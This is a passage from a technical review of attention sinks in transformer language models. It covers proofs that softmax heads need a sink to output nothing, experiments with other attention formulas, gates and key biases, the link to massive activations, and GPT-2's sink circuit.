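At a non-trigger position, the ordinary tokens' contributions must add up to almost nothing, but large contributions could in principle cancel. Ran-Milo rules this out by looking at very short sequences. With only BOS and one ordinary token, the ordinary token's contribution has nothing to cancel against, so its length is at most 2η. A similar argument with two ordinary tokens limits the length of the earlier one's contribution to 4η. In a longer sequence, the extra tokens add to the softmax denominator, so the weight on any given token can only fall. Therefore, at every non-trigger position,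 each ordinary token's weight times the length of its value vector is at most 4η.

If BOS receives less than 1 − ε of the attention at some non-trigger position, the other tokens share at least ε. With ε = 0.1 and 15 other tokens, at least one must have a weight of at least 0.0067, and its value vector can be no longer than about 600η. As the error approaches zero, the model has to erase that token's content almost completely.

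But the correct output at the trigger depends on the same content. If such erasure happens on more than a negligible share of inputs, the erased tokens must include two that are identical except for one random entry, where they differ by some fixed amount. Placing each of them between BOS and a trigger at position 3 gives two sequences whose correct outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens. In the model, both tokens contribute almost nothing to the output, which leaves a multiple of the trigger's value vector. The attention on the trigger may depend on the middle token, so the size of that multiple can change, but this only moves the output along one line. With at least two random entries to choose from, one can always pick a pair whose correct outputs differ in another direction, so the model gets at least one of the two sequences wrong.

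The contradiction arises because a head has only one value matrix. That matrix can't remove a token's contribution at some query positions and preserve it at others, so the attention weights have to suppress it where it should have no effect.

The proof has an extra step for positions after the trigger. The trigger's value vector must have a length of at least 1 − 2η, because the model has to output the trigger's content when the trigger comes directly after BOS. Later positions can therefore give the trigger a weight of at most 4η/(1 − 2η), which is about 0.04 for an error of 0.01. Removing the trigger then reduces these positions to the earlier case.

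Ran-Milo also trained models on the task with 16-token sequences, stopping when the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. On 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, the one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, with hardly any variation between sequences.

### Why the result is weaker for several layers

For a model with several softmax layers, Ran-Milo proves only that a sink appears in at least one layer. On almost all inputs with the trigger at position 3 or later, some layer has a non-trigger position, other than BOS, that puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on BOS. The layer and position may vary between inputs.

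The proof uses only position 2, which can see only BOS and itself. If no layer gives BOS more than 1 − ε of the attention at that position, each layer keeps at least a share ε of token 2. After D layers, at least ε^D of it remains, and the argument continues as before. A model could therefore satisfy the theorem if position 2 attended to BOS in one layer and no later position did. Over 16 tokens, a head with that pattern would give BOS an average of 2/16, or 0.125, of its attention, well below Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a sink in the usual sense.

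The proof also requires much greater accuracy as depth increases. It limits the length of token 2's value vector to 2η/ε^D, which for ε = 0.1 is 20η with one layer and 20,000η with four. With an error η of 0.01, the four-layer limit is 200, which is no restriction when the random entries lie between −1 and 1.

The trained models had more sinks than the proof requires. In a two-layer model with two heads per layer, all four heads had strong sinks on the test sequence that Ran-Milo shows. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. These models had residual connections, which the theorem leaves out.

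### The same task without a sink

Ran-Milo then shows that one layer of ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without attending to BOS. Let t be the trigger entry of a token and o the entry that marks an ordinary token. The query and key matrices can be set so that the score from position i to position k is

s(i, k) = t(i) · (t(k) + o(k))

At a non-trigger position, t(i) is 0, so every score is 0 and the head outputs exactly zero. At the trigger, the score is 0 for BOS and 1 for every other token. Dividing these scores by j − 1 gives the weights for the required mean. For example, a trigger at position 4 has weights 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

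A softmax head with the same scores would instead write the average of all the tokens at every non-trigger position.

In ReLU models with one, two and four layers trained on the task, attention on BOS was also near zero. Guo and colleagues likewise found that ReLU attention removed the sink on Bigram-Backcopy.

The ReLU has no effect in this construction because none of the scores is negative. Raw dot products divided by j − 1 would give the same output. The construction works because all the weights at a position can be zero.

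Ran-Milo's proof extends to any form of attention that meets two conditions: the weights at each position always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and adding another token never raises the weight of an existing one. The total does not have to be one, so a head with a guaranteed total of 0.2 would have the same problem on this task.

### What the theorem leaves open

An MLP after the attention layer would make the sink unnecessary in principle. The head could write the running mean at every position into spare dimensions, and the MLP could delete it wherever there was no trigger. If m is one entry of the mean, between −1 and 1, and t is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, the formula

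ReLU(m + 2t − 1) − t

gives m at the trigger and 0 everywhere else. A softmax head could compute the mean by giving BOS a very low score and all other tokens the same score, so the model would have no sink.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a full transformer layer needs a sink, even on this task. Training still seems to favour one. Guo and colleagues' one-layer model had an MLP but formed a sink on Bigram-Backcopy, perhaps because it is simpler to avoid writing something than to write it and then delete it.

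Language modelling also tolerates more error than the task does. The training loss is an average, so a head can sometimes add a little noise without raising the loss much. The required output of an individual head is unknown, and there may be no clear line between positions where the head is needed and positions where it is not. Ran-Milo's inputs also mark BOS and the trigger in separate entries, whereas in a language model earlier layers would have to produce these markers.

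Other tasks may require a sink for the same reason. Ran-Milo expects the proof to extend to tasks in which the head must retrieve one marked token and ignore the rest, but leaves a full account of which tasks require sinks to later work. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, provide experimental evidence from a related task. They trained a single head on random vectors and a fixed direction. The head had to output zero for tokens that pointed to one side of that direction and reproduce all other tokens. In every run they tested, one token ended up with a value vector close to zero, and the head used that token when it had to output zero. The head could also have produced zero by combining several value vectors that cancelled out, but it did not learn to do so in these runs.

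They also prove why a strong sink needs a small value vector if the head is to stay silent. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then the sink's value vector can be no longer than

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output has length at most 0.01, and the other tokens' value vectors have length at most 1, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.063.

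### Replacing softmax in language models

Gu and colleagues ran a different kind of test on natural text, changing the attention formula in their 60-million-parameter model. The table shows the results. Its second column is inferred from each formula and corresponds roughly to the first of Ran-Milo's two conditions.

| How scores become weights | Can all the weights be near zero? | Heads with a sink (%) | Loss on new text |
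|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | No | 30.24 | 3.74 |
| Product of positive query and key features, divided by the total | No | 53.65 | 4.19 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| ELU + 1 (always positive) | Yes | 0.80 | 3.69 |
| Plain dot product | Yes | 0.00 | 3.99 |
| Dot product of MLP outputs | Yes | 0.74 | 3.91 |
| Dot product of MLP outputs, divided by the size of the total or by 1, whichever is larger | Yes | 0.19 | 3.85 |

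The two sigmoid rows provide the cleanest comparison because the models differ only in whether they divide the attention weights by their total. With that division, 30.24% of heads have a sink, and without it almost none do. The exponential function in softmax is therefore not essential, since sigmoid attention with this division forms even more sinks than softmax.

Dividing by a total doesn't always lead to sinks, since the model in the last row does this and has almost none. Its products can be negative, so they can cancel in the total, and the divisor never falls below 1. A head can therefore keep all its weights small. This is what one would expect if sinks form because heads can't output zero.

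Poor training can't easily explain these results. The plain dot-product model would be weak evidence on its own, because its loss is clearly higher than the softmax model's (3.99 against 3.73). Something else about its training might have prevented sinks, since models with small learning rates also form few. But the unnormalised sigmoid model has a slightly lower loss than the softmax model, and the model with the highest loss in the table has the most sinks.

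The usual sink score assumes attention weights that add up to one. For most of the variants, Gu and colleagues therefore divided each weight by the total, only to compute the score, and used absolute values where weights could be negative. This can overstate sinks, so scores near zero are more convincing than high ones. For example, if a sigmoid head gives the first token a weight of 0.002 and each of 20 others a weight of 0.0001, it writes almost nothing, but the adjusted measure gives the first token half of the attention.

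Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1-billion-parameter models. The softmax model had sinks in 45.11% of its heads and a loss of 3.07, while the model with unnormalised sigmoid attention had sinks in 2.46% of its heads and a loss of 3.10. Sinks therefore stayed rare in the larger sigmoid model, even though softmax models have them at smaller sizes. These runs don't establish whether sinks would stay rare with sigmoid attention at 100 billion parameters.

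Massive activations, like sinks, appeared in the models whose attention weights were non-negative and added up to one, and were absent from those with independent weights, including the 1-billion-parameter sigmoid model. This fits the view that massive activations often help to create sinks. A model in which a sink serves no purpose would be less likely to develop the activations that help create one.

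Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks come "at least partially" from the dependence between attention weights. Their caution is reasonable, since changing the attention formula also changes how gradients reach the queries and keys. The results also fit the over-mixing explanation, because a head without normalisation can limit mixing by keeping all its weights small, so it wouldn't need a sink for that purpose.

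### Giving heads a key that belongs to no token

If heads need somewhere to put surplus attention, it should not have to be a token. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding learned vectors to the softmax model. A key bias is an extra key that every position can attend to, and it can have its own value vector. The table compares several versions.

| Addition to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition (%) | Heads with a sink on the first text token (%) | Loss on new text |
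|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned token before every text | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in each head | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Learned key in each head, with a value of zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned value only, added to each head's output | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

Adding a key bias removes the sink on the first token. The weights on all keys still add up to one, but the weights on actual tokens can now be close to zero. A value bias doesn't remove the sink, because the weights on tokens still have to add up to one.

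This comparison helps with the earlier disagreement over whether sinks mainly provide a constant term or mainly absorb attention. The model still has a sink when a value bias provides a constant term directly, but it no longer has one on the first token when given a key bias with a value of zero, which provides no constant term. Both results favour absorption, but they aren't decisive, because a value bias adds the same vector at every position, whereas a sink's contribution can vary with the attention it receives.

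Heads use the extra key as a sink only if attending to it is harmless. Gu and colleagues fixed the direction of its value vector and increased the length. At length 1, 70.03% of heads had a sink on the extra key. The share fell to 44.43% at length 5 and 1.51% at length 20, when 25.88% of heads again had a sink on the first token. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout. Massive activations also returned as the vector got longer.

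When Gu and colleagues added a key, the share of heads with a sink rose from about 18% to more than 70%, while the loss hardly changed. Many heads evidently use a sink when one is available, even if they don't need it much. The percentage of heads with a sink is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on sinks. However, a model that has learned to use the extra vectors does depend on them, since removing them after training made it much worse.

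Sun and colleagues made a similar change to a small GPT-2 and looked at massive activations. They gave each head a learned key k′ and a learned value v′, so that its output became

softmax([QKᵀ, Qk′] / √d) · [V; v′]

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three versions of GPT-2: a standard model, one with a learned sink token at the start of each text, and one with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. Each was trained for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, and all three reached the same validation result. The standard model and the one with a sink token had massive activations. The model with extra keys and values did not, and its largest activations grew only gradually from layer to layer. Most of its attention went to the extra keys, even in the first layer.

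Three other changes failed to remove massive activations. One was a value bias, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Another added an extra dimension to the queries and keys. The third is more surprising. It used a key and value that were both fixed at zero, which is the same as adding 1 to the softmax denominator:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (1 + exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

This head can output nearly zero without a sink, but the extra key's logit is always 0, so the head has to push every other score far below 0 to do so. With 99 ordinary keys, each needs a score of about −9.2 for their combined attention to fall to 0.01. A learned key is easier to use because the query can point towards it when the head is idle and away from it when the head is active.

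The failure of this version shows a limit of the normalisation argument. Ran-Milo's theorem gives conditions under which a sink is necessary, but training may still produce a sink when it isn't necessary, and massive activations can persist in a model that could in principle work without them.

The bias experiments also support Ran-Milo's warning about attempts to suppress sinks. Attention weights still sum to one under a penalty on attention to BOS, so the penalty may either make it harder for heads to produce near-zero output or move the sink to another token. In Gu and colleagues' models, sinks moved readily to whichever key was easiest to use.

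### Toy models without the constraint

A toy transformer with bilinear attention doesn't have to form a sink, whatever its size. Its attention weights are the products of two dot-product patterns, so a weight is zero if either is zero. Ran-Milo's construction carries over with little change, because the first pattern can use the scores from the ReLU solution and the second can be 1 for every pair of tokens. Without a division by j − 1, the head would output the sum instead of the mean, but it would still output exactly zero at all other positions.

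Bilinear attention can explain why a toy model has no sink, separately from small size or an undemanding task. On Ran-Milo's task, a one-layer softmax model with 16 numbers per token needs a sink, but a bilinear-attention model with a thousand times as many parameters would not. If a bilinear-attention toy has no sink, making it larger probably won't produce one, but changing its attention to softmax might. This applies only if the attention, and not just the MLP, is bilinear.

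The measurements closest to bilinear attention come from Gu and colleagues. Their plain dot-product model had no heads with a sink, and their two models with MLP-transformed queries and keys had almost none. Bilinear attention multiplies two plain dot-product patterns together, so it would probably give a similar result. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* compares the loss of its much larger bilinear-attention models with that of softmax models, but does not compare where their attention goes. The trained models are public, so checking them for sinks would be fairly easy.

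The models in that post normalise their queries and keys, which complicates such a measurement because a query can't shrink to zero as it does in Ran-Milo's construction. A head can be idle only if its query is orthogonal to the keys in at least one of the two patterns, which is possible but may be harder to learn than setting a query to zero. Researchers should therefore measure the size of each head's output as well as the share of attention that each token receives.

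The two-layer bilinear transformer that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained on The Pile would be a useful smaller case. Training the same model with softmax attention on the same data would show how much of any difference comes from the attention formula. A context much longer than 128 tokens would be better, since with a shorter one the softmax model might not have a sink either.

A vertical stripe in the attention pattern of a bilinear model would not by itself contradict the normalisation account. Fesser and colleagues distinguish sinks that silence a head from broadcast sinks, which send the same useful vector to many positions. They trained a two-layer softmax model to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position. The first layer attended mostly to that token, whose value vector was as long as those of the other tokens. This kind of broadcasting could be useful in any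 form of attention. The selected token carries information, so it isn't a sink in the stricter sense, but the attention pattern looks much the same, and the two cases have to be distinguished by the length of the value vector.

### Large models that can switch a head off

Some large models now have a way to silence a head without a sink, which brings them closer to toy models that have none. One method is gated attention. A gate computed from the token at position i multiplies the head's output there:

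output(i) = g(i) · (A(i, 1)·v₁ + … + A(i, i)·vᵢ)

The softmax weights still add up to one, but the head writes nothing if g(i) is zero. Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't apply, because the model no longer has to use the weights to make the head write nothing. Ran-Milo cites a 2025 paper by Qiu and colleagues, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, for the finding that gated models have no sinks. Models based on Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, also have no sinks.

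Where the gate is applied probably matters. A gate on the output can switch the head off at individual positions. A gate on the value vectors shrinks a token's value for every later position at once, so when the head should be off at only some positions, it still has to attend to a token whose value adds little to its output. This may be why the sink survived in the experiment with value gates mentioned earlier.

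Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models gate the output in this way. Su and colleagues found that this gating shrinks the peaks in activation size but doesn't remove them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead use a learned sink logit b, which adds exp(b) to the softmax denominator. This resembles the version with an added 1 that Sun and colleagues tested, except that training sets the size of the term. It is less flexible than a learned key because b is the same for every query. A large b makes it easy for the head to be idle, but relevant tokens then need even higher scores when the head is active. This may help explain why the 20-billion-parameter model still has massive activations at BOS, although a need for a constant term would also explain them.

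These designs complicate the contrast between toy and large models. A softmax toy model with a strong sink may be a better guide to attention in Llama 3.1 than in Qwen3.5, while a toy model without sinks may be a better guide to Qwen3.5. The match has to be checked in each case, because a gate removes only one reason for sinks, which is that a head needs to attend to some token to silence its output. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to vision transformers, they no longer detected sinks that silenced heads, but broadcast sinks became more common.

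## Whether the toy mechanism is the one large models use

Two transformers can both put most of a head's attention on the first token through different mechanisms. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not which weights produced the high score or what the head then outputs. The Bigram-Backcopy model of Guo and colleagues has only one layer, so the head's own query and key matrices give BOS its high score. In large models, the sink also depends on computation in earlier layers.

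### How a feed-forward layer creates a massive activation

The route starts in an early MLP layer, also known as a feed-forward layer. Llama and Qwen models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU. For a normalised input vector h, it computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate·h) ⊙ (W_up·h))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero.

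Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2-7B, SiLU changes very little for the tokens that acquire massive activations. Leaving it out turns entry k of the output into a quadratic form, which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries:

output(k) ≈ hᵀ·S(k)·h

The symmetric matrix S(k) comes directly from the layer's weights. In the few dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue λ of this matrix is far larger than the rest, which leaves

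output(k) ≈ λ·(s·h)²

Here s is the unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The layer takes the input's component along s, squares it and multiplies the result by λ.

Squaring makes the layer very selective. A normalised vector with 4,096 entries has length 64, so (s·h)² is 4,096 times the squared cosine of the angle between s and h. A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 3,300λ. A token that points in a random direction has an expected squared cosine of 1/4,096, so it gets only about λ on average.

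All the dimensions with massive activations have nearly the same s, so their values rise together, and the ratios between their values equal the ratios between their eigenvalues. This is why the ratios are nearly fixed, which after normalisation gives a sink token almost the same key in every text. The layers in between add 100 to 1,000 times less to these dimensions, so the large values stay in the residual stream until a late MLP layer cancels them using the same kind of amplifier with the opposite sign.

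The attention layers before the amplifier make the first token point along s. This token attends only to itself, so each of these layers applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in Llama 2-7B's vocabulary in first position and found that 31,887 of the 32,000 acquired massive activations there, though they rarely did elsewhere. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Periods and newlines come to point along s in a similar way, because in several early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

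The evidence for the amplifier is strong because the amplifier can be read directly from the weights. The explanation of how tokens come to point along s is less certain. The vocabulary test shows that position matters more than the token, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the linear map.

### Removing one and keeping the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time to separate sinks from massive activations. They adapted Gu and colleagues' sink score to count a sink on any token in the first half of a 64-token text.

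| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Ordinary MLP without a gate | 10.1 | 69.3 | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer instead of each MLP | 12.5 | 58.9 | 688 |
| Attention layers instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9 | 637 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
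| Squashing each entry separately instead of normalising | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Loss counted only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |

The sixth row is the clearest case of sinks without massive activations. The largest activation is 92, below the usual minimum of 100, but 42% of heads still have a sink and perplexity is slightly better than in the baseline. Normalising each layer's output prevents any single layer from adding several thousand to the stream at once. In the other two models with altered normalisation, the largest activation is much smaller than in the baseline but still above 100. Without the medians, we can't tell whether these values meet the full definition of massive.

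The last two rows suggest that the reverse is also possible. When the loss counts only late positions, the largest activation grows to as much as ten times its usual size, while sinks become rare. This evidence is weaker because the sinks were measured on 64-token texts. These end long before position 1,024, so the score covers only positions where the loss ignored the models' predictions. Training did not directly penalise a noisy head there, and the same heads may have sinks at later positions.

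The attention-only model has a largest activation of 637, which is surprising because MLP layers create the massive activations in ordinary models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that linear and attention layers build up large values gradually over many layers, whereas an MLP can do it in one step. A deep attention-only toy could therefore develop very large activations too, although the results from small toys suggested otherwise. The lack of MLP layers is a good explanation for the absence of massive activations only when the model is also shallow.

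Moving the normalisation also changes where large values appear. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalises the input to each layer and leaves the residual stream unscaled. Post-norm models normalise the stream after each layer adds its output. Gu and colleagues trained their 60-million-parameter model with post-norm and found a sink in 13.54% of heads, compared with 18.18% for pre-norm. The post-norm model had massive activations only in the sums before normalisation, so recording only the normalised stream would have missed them.

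### The sink circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has learned position vectors and a learned bias that each head adds to its queries, and Llama has neither. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 uses both to form a sink.

Let b be the query bias of a head. Before the division by √d, the score that position i gives to position j is

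s(i, j) = (W_q·xᵢ)·(W_k·xⱼ) + b·(W_k·xⱼ) + terms that are the same for every j

Softmax ignores the terms that are the same for every j. The second term depends on j but not on i, so if it is large for the first token, every later token gives the first token a high score regardless of the later token's content.

The second term is large because the first-layer MLP turns the first position vector, p₁, into a signal with very large values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In most later layers, the query bias and key matrix together have their largest weights in these same dimensions. The first token's key therefore points in roughly the same direction as the query bias, while the position signals of other tokens tend to point away from it.

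Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the model at a time. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. For each change, they measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to position 1, across all heads in the later layers except the last layer.

| Change | Attention on position 1 |
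|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Position signals from the MLP swapped between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero, position vector kept | 0.561 |
| All MLP layers skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three large dimensions set to zero | 0.367 |
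| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 0.563 |

If heads spread their attention evenly in this test, position 1 would receive about 0.034 of it. By that standard, swapping the MLP's position signals removes the sink from position 1 entirely, while swapping the raw position vectors has almost no effect. The later layers must therefore be responding to the signal the MLP computes from the position vector rather than to the vector itself. The first token's identity has little effect on the sink.

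Ran-Milo and colleagues describe every part of the circuit as necessary, but this is too strong for some parts. Without query biases, position 1 still receives about seven times the attention it would get from an even spread, and without the key weights for the three large dimensions it receives about eleven times as much. They acknowledge that other parts of the model must contribute. Skipping all the MLP layers is also a crude test of what the first MLP layer does, because it damages much else in the model.

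### Different parts, similar arrangement

Each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from some other model that has sinks. Many models with sinks have no query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite work by Hong and Lee (2025) in which sinks persist without MLP layers. Gu and colleagues found a sink in 20.35% of heads in a model with no position information. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces sinks in all transformers.

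This conclusion holds for the specific parameters but not necessarily for a more abstract description. They note that a model without a query bias could get the same effect from a feature that is constant across tokens, because its query matrix would turn that feature into a constant part of every query. Llama would then have much the same arrangement as GPT-2. In both, an early MLP gives the first token a few huge values, those values produce a distinctive key, and a component shared by all queries matches that key. The models differ in where the first token's signal comes from (a position vector in GPT-2, the repeated self-attention of the first token in Llama) and in how the queries come to share a component.

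Súkeník and colleagues provide some evidence for such a shared component. They measured the angle between the BOS vector and 256 other token vectors at the input to each attention layer, using 50 texts. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, no other token's vector had a positive cosine with that of BOS. If z₀ is the vector of BOS and zᵢ and zⱼ are those of two other tokens, a head can use the scores

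score from i to j = −(zᵢ·z₀)·(z₀·zⱼ)

Both factors in brackets are negative for ordinary tokens, so ordinary tokens give each other negative scores. The second factor is positive for BOS, so every ordinary token gives BOS a positive score. Larger weights in the head can turn this difference into a strong sink.

The same geometry therefore makes a sink possible in models with and without query biases. This isn't evidence that their heads use this particular formula, and Súkeník and colleagues don't identify which part of the model turns the tokens away from BOS.

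### Heads that switch off without a sink

A toy model and a large one could also do a similar job with different attention patterns. A head with a diagonal pattern, where each token attends mainly to itself, can write something based on the current token, which a head with a perfect sink cannot do. Such a head acts much like a small linear layer applied to each position separately. Súkeník and colleagues call this a soft switch and reserve "hard switch" for a head that writes zero.

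A head counted as diagonal if at least 40% of its attention was on the diagonal. This was true of 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. Llama's figure is low partly because so many of its heads have sinks, and more than 10% of its heads without sinks are diagonal.

If a head has to write exactly zero at some tokens and copy earlier tokens at others, a diagonal pattern usually won't work. The head may later have to copy a token that it must ignore now, so that token's value vector can't be zero. Súkeník and colleagues prove that such a head has to use a sink if BOS has a value vector of zero and the token vectors meet certain geometric conditions. One sufficient condition is that the token vectors all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, which prevents their values from cancelling. The token vectors meet this condition in the middle layers of the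 three models, since their cosines with BOS are negative there.

When it is acceptable for the head to write something, whether it forms a sink or a diagonal pattern depends on which needs smaller weights. In the simplest case, with n tokens whose vectors are all at right angles, a sink needs weights of size κ√n and a diagonal pattern needs weights of size κn, where κ depends on how sharply the head must pick one token. The sink needs smaller weights because all the tokens can use the same direction to attend to it, while each token needs its own direction to attend to itself.

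| Tokens in the sequence | Cost of a sink | Cost of a diagonal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2κ | 10κ |
| 1,000 | 32κ | 1,000κ |

Real token vectors are not all at right angles to each other, but trained single-layer models showed a similar difference. On a copying task with contexts of more than 100 tokens, the diagonal pattern's cost grew almost in proportion to context length, while the sink's cost hardly grew.

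A sink thus has much less advantage over a diagonal head in a toy model with ten-token sequences than in a language model. If the toy model lacks sinks, a researcher should look for diagonal heads before concluding that its heads never need to be idle. This is an inference from what each kind of head requires, because Súkeník and colleagues did not compare toy models with large ones in this way.

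### What a toy would need to follow the same route

To reproduce the large-model mechanism, a toy model needs enough layers for an attention layer to turn the first token towards s, an MLP to amplify it, and a later attention layer to use the result. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a residual-state peak needs more than two full layers. One-layer models can't reproduce this way of making a sink, though they can show that an idle head needs one.

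The toy also needs pre-norm, with a normalisation that rescales the whole vector instead of squashing each entry separately.

A gated MLP doesn't seem to be necessary for massive activations or sinks. The 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary MLP had more sinks than the gated one, and its massive activation was nearly as large. The quadratic formula describes how SwiGLU produces the large values, but other layers can produce them differently.

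If large models use the toy mechanism, they should need Adam or a similar optimiser to form a peak, since Guo and colleagues' toy formed none with SGD. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied only the settings of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. When they changed how long past gradients influence its updates, the largest activation ranged from 1,855 to 3,818. None of these runs used SGD, so they are only indirect evidence that the optimiser matters in large models.

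Small heads may be an overlooked obstacle to sinks in toy models. With 32 heads per layer, reducing each from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.1% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 291. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that small heads have too little room to keep the sink's key apart from other keys. Small heads don't always prevent sinks, because Ran-Milo's theorem requires a sink on his task whatever the head size. On ordinary text, though, a toy model with eight-dimensional heads may have few sinks just because its heads are small.

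A bilinear MLP could act as the amplifier because it computes quadratic forms exactly for every input, whereas SwiGLU only approximates them, and only for certain tokens. If a bilinear toy model learned the same amplifier, the eigenvector method of Pearce and colleagues would show one dominant eigenvalue shared by a few output dimensions. This is an inference from the formulas, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not train a bilinear model, and training may not produce an amplifier even in a layer that can represent one.

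The two layers would also behave differently for a token that points directly away from s. A bilinear layer would amplify it as much as a token that points along s, because the square of a negative number is positive. In SwiGLU, SiLU would reduce the gate's value to about zero, so the token would stay ordinary. A bilinear toy might therefore give massive activations to tokens that would stay ordinary in a Llama model, or it might have to learn to keep ordinary tokens away from both s and its opposite. Its attention would still have to be softmax rather than bilinear.

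### Whether the function transfers

These results may mean that toy and large models form sinks for the same purpose but with different components, or that findings from a toy model apply only to that model. The best evidence for a common purpose comes from gated attention, which lets a head output almost nothing without a sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried several gates in their 7-billion-parameter model.

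| Gate | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| One per head, set by the current residual-stream vector | 6.4 | 186 |
| One for all heads at a position, set by the current vector | 31.2 | 316 |
| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3 | 1,884 |
| Set only by the token's embedding | 31.1 | 1,966 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout. The gate that nearly removed the sinks can turn each head up or down depending on the context, as the sink does in Bigram-Backcopy. A fixed gate can't do this, and it left most of the sinks in place. The idle-head account from the toy models predicts this difference, which would be hard to explain if sinks in large models had nothing to do with controlling a head's output.

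The models with altered normalisation also suggest that sinks formed by different mechanisms serve a common purpose. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues blocked the usual mechanism, which relies on massive activations, the models still developed sinks in another way and reached about the same perplexity. The models had the same size and training data, so neither can explain the change in mechanism.

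But the sink's purpose may be somewhat different in large models. In Bigram-Backcopy, a head is either copying or idle. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observe that, apart from the sink, the sink heads in their models attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they argue that the sink helps these heads ignore distant text. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the sink and 0.4 to the last few tokens is limiting its output without switching it off, which has no clear counterpart in the toy task.

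Large models probably don't produce sinks with the same circuit as the toy. The one-layer toy has no massive activations, and the GPT-2 circuit depends on parts that Llama doesn't have. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that the GPT-2 circuit could also change or split into several in larger models of the same design. A toy can therefore help predict whether a change such as gating will remove sinks from a large model, but not which weights an engineer would have to edit to remove them.

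Tests of what a sink does can compare two models without assuming that their parts correspond. Fesser and colleagues ran such tests on image models by changing a sink's value vector. Where the sink seemed to silence a head, setting the sink's value to zero changed little, but giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted the model's output. Removing the sink's contribution did more damage where the sink seemed to broadcast information. Applying the same changes to a toy model and a large language model would show whether their sinks serve the same function.

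## Reading attention patterns when most attention goes to a sink

An attention pattern is the table of weights that a head assigns from each position to every position it can attend to. Researchers often plot this table and treat the tokens with the largest weights as the important ones. In a large language model, many of these plots show little more than a bright column at the first token, so readers have to decide how to handle that column.

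Some researchers treat the sink's column in the attention map as empty. The survey by Su and colleagues defines a sink as a token that receives much attention but contributes little, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) calls the sink "semantic-agnostic". On this view, one can delete the column and read what remains. Others think the column is informative, either because it shows whether the head is doing anything or because the sink token holds information about the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes the dispute as whether the sink is a null position or a staging area, where the model stores information for later use.

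The two positions are easier to compare if we separate the sink's attention weight from its value vector. Even when the value vector is close to zero, we can still learn a good deal about the head from the weight.

### A weight is not a contribution

In an early example, *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads of a 12-layer BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token, which occurs twice in each passage. If attention had been spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators together would have received about 1/64 of it.

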